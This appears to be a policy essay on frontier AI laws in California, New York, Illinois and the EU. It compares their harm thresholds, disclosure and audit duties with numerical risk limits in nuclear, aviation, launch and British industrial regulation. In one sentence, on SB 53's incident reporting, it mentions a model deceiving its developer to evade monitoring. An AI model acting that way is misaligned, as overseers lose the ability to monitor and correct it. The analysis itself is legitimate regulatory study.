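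The harm threshold works in the same way as long as the rest of the law stays in place. SB 1047's duties were expressly in addition to those in other laws and limited no existing remedy. SB 53 is narrower. Wiener described it to the committee in July 2025 as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to the CalMatters transcript. If people use a model to help kill 49 others, they are still guilty of murder, and the victims' families can still sue the developer for negligence. Wiener did not treat harms outside the definition as tolerable. Asked in September about worst cases, he brought up models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and called this "catastrophic for that family" even though the bill might not cover it.

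The Public Press showed the same confusion when it divided SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. The penalty is for breaking the act's rules, for example by failing to report an incident, so a developer could owe it when nobody had died, or owe no penalty after a catastrophe if it had obeyed every rule. Compensation for deaths is separate. The calculation does show how small the fine is for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

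But the answer depends on other laws covering the smaller harms, and a statute can override those laws. In the text published by the California Legislature, SB 53 overrides only new city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it appears to leave local rules about smaller harms in place. Anthropic's draft would go further by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to TechSpot. Under such a rule, if the government had good evidence that a model was likely to help kill 40 people, no federal agency could suspend it on that ground. The families could sue after the attack, but before it the government would have to allow any danger below the threshold.

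The answer is also weaker where no other law covers the smaller harm. Suppose a safety employee at a large developer believes that a model could help someone kill 40 people, and her managers ignore her. SB 53 protects her if she reports a breach of the act or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a breach of some other law. A danger of 40 deaths is not a catastrophic risk, and releasing the model may break no law. If she goes to the attorney general and the company fires her, she may have no protection under either statute, although SB 53 would protect a colleague who reported a danger of 51 deaths.

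## What developers must do about the risk

A harm threshold determines which risks a law covers, but not what a developer must do about them. Laws and bills with similar definitions of catastrophe differ widely in how much they demand of developers. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety methods and follow them, and Illinois adds a yearly audit. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would also have banned releasing models that were too dangerous.

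Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could give a chemist expert-level help in making a nerve agent. An attack could kill 200 people, enough to meet the definition in all of these laws and bills, but nobody at the company knows how likely an attack is.

### Disclosure in California and New York

Under SB 53, the company could release this model unless its own safety framework prevented it. In the text archived by AGORA, a large frontier developer must publish such a framework, describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, though it may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The public would probably still learn that the company had found a danger.

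The developer is legally required to comply with the framework. If the company had promised never to release a model that gave expert-level help with chemical weapons, and then released this one, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Even the smallest company in this class earns $1 million in less than a day. The act sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents.

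A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can be far smaller than a catastrophe and still count. One injury is enough if it results from thieves copying a model or from the developer losing control of one. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. However, the developer would probably not have to report an incident in which a paying customer used the model to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people.

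New York's amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same framework with slightly stronger wording. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but this statement identifies the company's owners and contacts and need not address whether the model is safe.

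### Audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires large developers to have frameworks and to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report covers the developer's compliance, any material deviations and its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the attorney general, who can seek the same penalties as in New York.

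Suppose the nerve-agent company's framework promises that two outside chemists will review its test results before every release. An auditor could ask for the reviews, check their dates and report that the company skipped one. But if the framework allows the company to release any model that does not design a new nerve agent, an auditor could find full compliance even though the model explains how to make a known one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as relatively modest because it checks whether developers follow their published frameworks, not whether their safeguards are adequate.

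Industry groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them, and that checking whether a company keeps its own promises doesn't require agreement on what is safe. This is a good answer for the audit Illinois adopted, but it would have been weaker for SB 1047, whose auditors would have had to assess compliance with all of a developer's main duties, including reasonable care. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 omitted it.

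### Bans on release

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden the company to release the nerve-agent model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Some duties would have begun before training. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Every year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough.

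In the New York State Senate's text, the first version of RAISE had a similar ban on deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither bill required official permission to deploy a model. The developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

| | Independent audit | Ban on dangerous releases | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
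|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE as amended | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE as first passed | No | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | Yearly from 2026 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |

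SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the size of the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for this limit, according to Brookings, which considered that it greatly weakened the bill because the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices before they led to harm. Under the bill's wording, however, a violation that led to a single death would have been enough, so the harm did not have to be a catastrophe.

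### Why the bans disappeared

Governor Newsom's veto ended California's ban, but his message did not criticise the ban itself. He objected to the computing threshold and complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also said regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and should keep pace with the technology. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

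The complaint about settings makes sense for a tool that screens job applicants, because the danger depends on the decision the tool helps to make. It makes less sense for misuse, because a poisoner could still use the nerve-agent model even if nearly all its other uses were planning holidays and correcting essays. SB 53 also uses a computing threshold and ignores the setting, yet Newsom signed it. The biggest change between the two bills was in the strength of the duties, which he had hardly discussed.

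In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban by replacing the whole bill. In December 2025 she sent legislators a version almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some changes, including keeping the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to California's 15 days. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they did not get the ban back.

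Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Her criticism was of the whole bill, but it fits the ban well, which did not explain how a developer should decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Lack of specificity does not fully explain the change, because "foreseeable and material risk" is no more specific. Industry pressure probably mattered more. Axios reported that AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53, and Berman and Oberfield also attribute the softer terms to lobbying by technology companies.

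### Words in place of a probability

With no probability threshold in any of these texts, a court would have to apply their general phrases to the facts.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 used the phrase "reasonable assurance", which concerns how confident a developer can be that its model is safe. A later version replaced it with "reasonable care", which is about the developer's conduct. The two standards can lead to different results when the science is immature. If the nerve-agent company ran every test known to experts and still could not tell whether its safeguards would stop a determined chemist, it would have taken reasonable care in testing but would not have reasonable assurance.

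SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies gives a court something concrete to examine, but it is a poor guide if the whole industry is careless.

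"Unreasonable risk" describes the danger itself, so the bans, read literally, applied even if a developer had tested carefully and missed the problem. This may be why the Future of Privacy Forum listed RAISE's ban under "strict liability". The label is misleading, because strict liability would apply even to reasonable risks, which the ban did not cover.

The current laws use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" only to determine what a developer must assess and disclose. If the nerve-agent company estimated the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year, it might decide that the risk was not material and leave it out of its summary. The attorney general could argue that this made the summary misleading, but could cite no number in the statute. SB 53 mentions "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but only in its legislative findings, which impose no duty.

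### The Hand test

A formula from Judge Learned Hand gives one way to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

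B < P × L.

Suppose a precaution would completely remove a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the precaution is due if it costs less than $100,000 a year:

0.0001 × $1 billion = $100,000.

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the limit is a thousand times higher:

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million.

The first amount might not pay for one experienced safety researcher, while the second would pay for a large department. If the precaution only halved the risk, both limits would fall by half.

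Both catastrophes meet the $1 billion threshold, but they justify very different spending. The threshold sets the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe, while the formula depends on the full range of possible losses. A biological weapon could plausibly cause a $1 trillion loss. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life, 73,000 deaths would amount to that much.

Larger disasters can make up most of the expected loss even if they are less likely. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 billion catastrophe and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion one. The expected losses are $100,000 and $10 million a year, so the rarer event accounts for 99 per cent of the total. A developer that used only the statute's $1 billion figure would underestimate the expected loss about a hundredfold.

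The formula is less helpful when nobody knows the probability. If the annual chance of the $1 billion catastrophe is 1 in 100, the developer should spend up to $10 million a year to remove the risk. If the chance is 1 in a million, the limit is $1,000. Experts could disagree by that much about the nerve-agent model with no clear evidence on either side.

Applying the formula to a ban on release also gives strange results. The burden of a ban includes the benefits people lose when the model is kept off the market. If those benefits are worth $2 billion a year, a $1 trillion catastrophe would justify a ban only if its annual probability was above 1 in 500. A $1 billion catastrophe would not justify one even if it were certain. A jury would be unlikely to accept that a company could knowingly release a model that was certain to kill dozens of people because its other users gained more. The formula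 works better for precautions that preserve most of the model's benefits, such as restricting advanced chemistry help to verified laboratories.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "systemic risk" without giving a number of deaths or amount of damage. The term roughly means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in the American laws.

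A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains one way to comply with the act, but companies can show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model.

Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must usually define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why staying within their criteria keeps the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or someone defeats its safeguards. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

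If the nerve-agent company signed the code and found the risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it could not release the model until it had made the risk acceptable. SB 53 requires only that a framework describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Signatories to the code must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and, before release, a detailed justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. European officials therefore have much more information to question than Californian officials do, although neither group has a fixed limit to enforce.

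### Whether companies set their own standard

The American laws let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A state attorney general can act if a company's framework omits a required subject or the company breaks it, but has little basis for objecting to a framework that covers every required subject and still permits dangerous releases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set standards for what makes a framework adequate. It also points out that several companies' frameworks contain commitments too vague for any auditor to check, such as saying the company "may" seek outside advice.

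Penalising companies for breaking their own promises can encourage this vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that helps with nerve agents, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release models that help with nerve agents, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A company can also weaken a promise before it releases a model. All three state laws require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but none requires it to get approval.

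The usual defence is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be useless next year, when every new model passes it. The EU has already had this problem with its computing threshold of 10^25 operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute copy of the code, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed the threshold, most of them no longer among the most advanced.

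This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't justify omitting a standard of adequacy altogether. A requirement to take reasonable care would not go out of date, because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. A limit on the acceptable probability of a catastrophe, like the numerical limits some other industries use, would not go out of date either. Companies could keep choosing their own tests, but they would have to show that the results met a standard they had not written.

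## Limits on the probability of disaster in other industries

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a threshold of 50 deaths, much like California's, but attaches a probability to it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how it makes decisions, HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at one site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A chemical plant where an accident could kill 200 neighbours may therefore stay open if such an accident is unlikely enough.

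US regulators of nuclear power, aviation and space launch also combine a type of harm with a limit on its likelihood.

| Activity | Limit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| UK industrial sites | Accidents killing 50 or more people: 1 in 5,000 a year per site | Guideline |
| US nuclear reactors | Severe damage to the core: 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor | Benchmark supporting a policy statement |
| US airliners | Each kind of catastrophic failure: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
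| US space launches | 0.0001 expected casualties among the public per launch | Binding rule |

### The British limit

HSE divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and even operators who meet the British limit must keep a tolerable risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn advice for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentioned a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so an operator close to the unacceptable level might have had to spend £16.5 million to save one life, compared with no more than £1.65 million under Judge Hand's formula.

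HSE took its limit from a political decision. Analysts studying industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, estimated the risk to nearby residents from a major accident. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The British figure therefore has a published origin, unlike California's, but it is based on what ministers accepted, which may not be what the residents would have chosen.

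The agency calls its criteria "merely guidelines" and warns that the 50-death limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Under the withdrawn advice, inspectors were not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely "societal", meaning risks of many deaths at once rather than a high risk for any one person. HSE still uses the wider framework, and a current HSE page describes the framework's principles as unaltered.

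To compare a site with the limit, analysts estimate how often each dangerous release might happen and how many people it would kill. Full studies take so much time and skill that operators were reluctant to do them, so HSE gave inspectors rougher methods and warned that these gave only an approximate level of risk.

### From 50 deaths to 5,000

Regulators use a frequency-severity curve, also called an F-N curve, to extend a limit for 50 deaths to accidents of other sizes, such as one killing 5,000 people. The curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents killing N or more people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so each step along them is a tenfold change, and a limit can be a straight sloping line.

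HSE's advice to inspectors assumed a slope of −1, which means that accidents killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. For 5,000 deaths, a hundred times the original number, the limit is

(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 5,000) = 1 / 500,000 a year.

A slope of −2 would make the limit a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
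|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

With a slope of −1, the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency is always 0.01 a year, so one accident killing 5,000 people counts the same as a hundred accidents killing 50 each. A steeper slope treats the single large accident as worse. It might be, because it could destroy a whole town and its hospitals together, but HSE's advice noted that researchers had recently questioned building this extra weight into the mathematics.

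The US state laws have no such curve, so each developer decides how much rarer an attack killing 51,000 people must be than one killing 51.

Regulators' limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents killing 1,000 people. British authorities treated a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office set the unacceptable level for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A legislature that borrowed one of these limits for AI would have to explain which industry it was copying and why.

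### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a reactor core partly melted. It published a proposal in February 1982, according to an NRC summary, and adopted a final policy statement in 1986.

The NRC's two main safety goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Numerical objectives help the commission judge whether plants meet these qualitative goals. Under one objective, quoted in an NRC staff paper, an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk from other accidents. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, this allows a risk of 1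 in 2 million a year.

Estimating the risk of death from a reactor accident means tracing the accident from a broken pump to radiation reaching a nearby town, and accounting for the weather and the evacuation. Core damage comes earlier in the sequence and is easier to estimate. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, so a fleet of 100 reactors at that benchmark would suffer it about once a century. The benchmark resembles a capability threshold for AI because both limit something engineers can assess more easily than deaths.

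Analysts estimate core damage with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chance that something goes wrong with the chances that successive safeguards fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail one time in 100, and its staff then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

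This route alone would use up the whole benchmark. A real assessment adds up the probabilities of many such routes and draws on records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

The goals are not binding. Travers, the NRC's head of operations, noted in the memo *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements at existing plants. The legal standard is "adequate protection", a phrase as general as "reasonable care". The commission has been cautious about giving numbers a larger role. In 1998 it told its staff not to include too many quantitative guidelines in a revised statement (NRC, 1999), and in 2000 it refused to make preventing core damage a goal in its own right. A later draft rule for advanced reactors went further by requiring an overall measure of risk.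 *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) called this requirement a departure from earlier practice.

### Aircraft failures

The binding rule for airliners requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. In guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has interpreted this as no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, does not have "the force and effect of law", and manufacturers may propose another way to show that they meet the rule.

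The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of that total.

Limiting each kind of failure therefore limits the total risk only if the count of possible failures is accurate. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all. One kind of failure at the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of happening in that fleet, but 100 kinds at the limit would together cause about six accidents. An AI law with a separate limit for each route to catastrophe would have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of the routes.

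No manufacturer can directly test for a failure expected once in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts with data on how often aircraft meet conditions such as icing. The FAA sponsored four studies of the standard probabilities for these conditions between 2002 and 2017. Because it doesn't fully trust the calculation, the FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

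### Casualties from space launches

The launch limit is the only one of the four that is itself binding law. Under the FAA regulation in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, a company may begin a flight only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 0.0001. Casualties include both deaths and serious injuries, as in the state AI laws. Since March 2026, all US launch licensing has come under the rules that contain this limit, according to the FAA (2026).

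The expected number is an average over everything that might happen. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty meets the limit exactly, and so does a 1 in a million chance of 100 casualties. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, the FAA has a separate rule for events with severe consequences. The company can satisfy it in any of three ways:

- being able to abort the flight;
- showing that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average;
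- demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough.

The second option does not account for the probability of the failure. SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, objects that even a very reliable spacecraft returning to Earth can fail this test simply because it passes over populated land.

Few companies could use the third option. FAA guidance gives the example of 87,000 flights without a failure, but SpARC reports that the agency has licensed only a little over 900 launches and 54 re-entries. The limit on expected casualties is workable despite this short record because companies can model where debris would fall and how many people would be there. The regulation requires accurate data, statistically valid methods, and results at least as cautious as those from past accidents, tests or other valid benchmarks.

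SpARC wants the FAA to consider raising the limits, which are based on ones that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago. It argues that companies now have better data and that the country depends more on space launches. People still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but having a number in law makes the stakes clear, since doubling the limit would allow twice as many expected casualties per launch.

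### A proposal for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define probability limits now and use them mainly to choose capability thresholds. A company would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. It would then work out how a model could contribute to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

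Suppose the nerve-agent company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the added chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Its analysts think that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt such an attack, and that the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit, so the company needs safeguards that at least halve it.

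The best reason for such a limit is that it directly concerns harm to the public. It also lets a company compare different dangers. A developer might find that it is spending heavily to prevent a small risk from cyberattacks while accepting a risk a hundred times larger from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates alone would reveal this, but think companies are more likely to act on estimates if there is a limit to compare them with. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. The limit still leaves developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

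The main objection is still that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, from the idea to the release of a weapon. This would make it harder to steer the result, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If there are five steps and each assessor's estimate is half the true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

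Two further objections are that regulators would have to specify which harms count, as the state laws do by listing routes to harm, and decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. Koessler and colleagues reply to the second that companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they release a model.

Even if regulators agreed on a number, they would still have to decide whether it applied to each model or to all models combined. The British limit covers one site. If ten frontier models were each allowed the same 1 in 5,000 a year, catastrophes would happen about once in 500 years on average. Keeping the combined risk to 1 in 5,000 would mean limiting each model to 1 in 50,000. The combined limit is arguably the better choice, because a chemical plant endangers the people around it, while a model can contribute to an attack anywhere in the world.

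For now, Koessler and colleagues want probability limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

### How far the comparison holds

Limits in the older industries depend on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a type of valve fails, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. An airliner design also stays in service for decades with few major changes, so evidence about its safety accumulates. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and developers often connect it to new tools after release.

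Deliberate misuse is a more serious difference. The FAA's guidance requires manufacturers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage. Unlike a bird, an attacker looks for a system's weakest part. Suppose an AI company has two filters that each miss 1 harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, only 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the same change of wording defeats both filters, as many as 1 in 100 could get through, and an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time.

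Where mature regulators cannot estimate probabilities, they set other kinds of requirements. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations depend on too many factors, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An equivalent approach to AI misuse would require specific safeguards, such as identity checks for users who want advanced chemistry help, and tests of how well those safeguards withstand attack.

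Supporters of numerical limits can reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for good data either. The NRC adopted its goals in 1986, five years before it published a major study of five plants that, according to the NRC, greatly improved its methods. HSE met a similar objection in Britain when it published its views on tolerable nuclear risk. It reported that many experts believed such estimates were too uncertain. A goal can be useful before anyone can measure performance against it precisely, because researchers can see from it what they need to measure and the public has something definite to dispute.

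This reply supports setting a goal for AI more than it supports a binding limit. Nuclear analysts in 1986 already had failure records for many components, but the commission still kept its goals out of the regulations. The FAA could make its launch limit binding because the path of falling debris is much easier to model than a terrorist's plans.

A published goal could still strengthen the state laws by giving courts a number to use when interpreting the word "material". If a state's goal were 1 in 100,000 a year, the nerve-agent company would struggle to argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack was immaterial.

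## Showing that a model is safe before it is trained

SB 1047 at first required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a positive safety determination. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 text allowed a developer to make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as the ability to enable a weapons attack with mass casualties. In judging whether a model might come close, the developer had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes made after training.

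Suppose the nerve-agent company had been planning its model under this rule. If it could make the determination, it would certify the finding under penalty of perjury, send it to a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division, and begin training with few other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but it would first have to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a detailed safety protocol. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm. After training, the company would have to test the model, and it could make the determination then if the results were good enough.

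A company that made an honest mistake would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the stricter duties. This protection did not cover a company that had ignored a reasonably foreseeable danger. But the April text, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), counted a danger as foreseeable only if a developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had already identified it. The first model with a new ability might pose a danger that none of them had identified.

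A mistaken positive determination could also do damage before anyone noticed the error. The determination exempted a model from the bill's security duties, so thieves might copy a dangerous model during training, while its developer still believed it was harmless.

### From determination to exemption to removal

On 16 April 2024 legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that developers no longer had to consider whether they qualified. The new name was more accurate, because a company that claimed the exemption was asking for fewer duties. A company that couldn't predict its model's abilities could accept all of the duties instead.

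Opponents objected to both versions. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) called a positive safety determination "effectively impossible" because the developer had to make it before anyone could know the model's capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce described a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to train a model in order to test it but could not train it until it had made the determination. Testing does require a model, but the Chamber of Commerce was wrong that a developer needed the determination before training. Only the separate rule on unreasonable risk could stop a developer from training, and the developer could satisfy that rule with strong safeguards even if the model was likely to be dangerous.

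In June 2024 a committee of the state assembly removed the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". It also argued that exempting some models completely made little sense when the bill treated all models above the computing threshold as inherently risky. The same analysis weakens this second argument by conceding that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, since an exemption was one way to correct a threshold that covered too many models.

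| Version of SB 1047 | Exemption before training | Standard the developer had to meet |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Developer had to consider whether it qualified | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability |
| 16 April 2024 | Optional | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability |
| Early June 2024 | Optional | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability |
| After the June committee amendments | None | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk |
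| As passed, August 2024 | None | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |

The bill that reached Newsom still imposed duties before training. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, every developer of a covered model had to have cybersecurity against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. The protocol had to explain how the company would test the model, including for the possibility that someone would modify it to be more dangerous. The company also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

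As Zvi Mowshowitz noted, the August amendments required specific tests before release instead of before training. The developer did not have to predict the results. The nerve-agent company would therefore have had to prepare for a dangerous model without first deciding whether it would build one.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one thing about a new model quite well, which is its average error. During training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it guesses on average. Researchers train several small models, plot their losses against the computing used, and extend the curve to a larger model. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual form of the curve as

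L(C) = αC^(−β),

where C is the amount of computing, L is the part of the loss that training can reduce, and α and β are numbers fitted to the small models. If β were 0.05, ten times as much computing would cut this loss by about 11 per cent.

A model's average loss is a poor measure of any particular ability. Text about nerve agents makes up a tiny share of the training data, so a model could become much better at chemistry with hardly any change in its overall loss. Hu and colleagues point out that two models with the same average loss can have very different errors on individual texts, and perhaps different abilities as a result.

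Some abilities also appear suddenly. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and a model must get all of them right. If the steps are independent and the model has the same chance of success at each one, its chance of completing the task is that number raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

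Testing only the whole task would show almost no improvement until the model was fairly good at every step, and then a steep rise. Testing each step separately would give earlier warning, though this does not always help. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some sudden improvements can look gradual under a different measure, while others remain sudden whichever measure researchers use.

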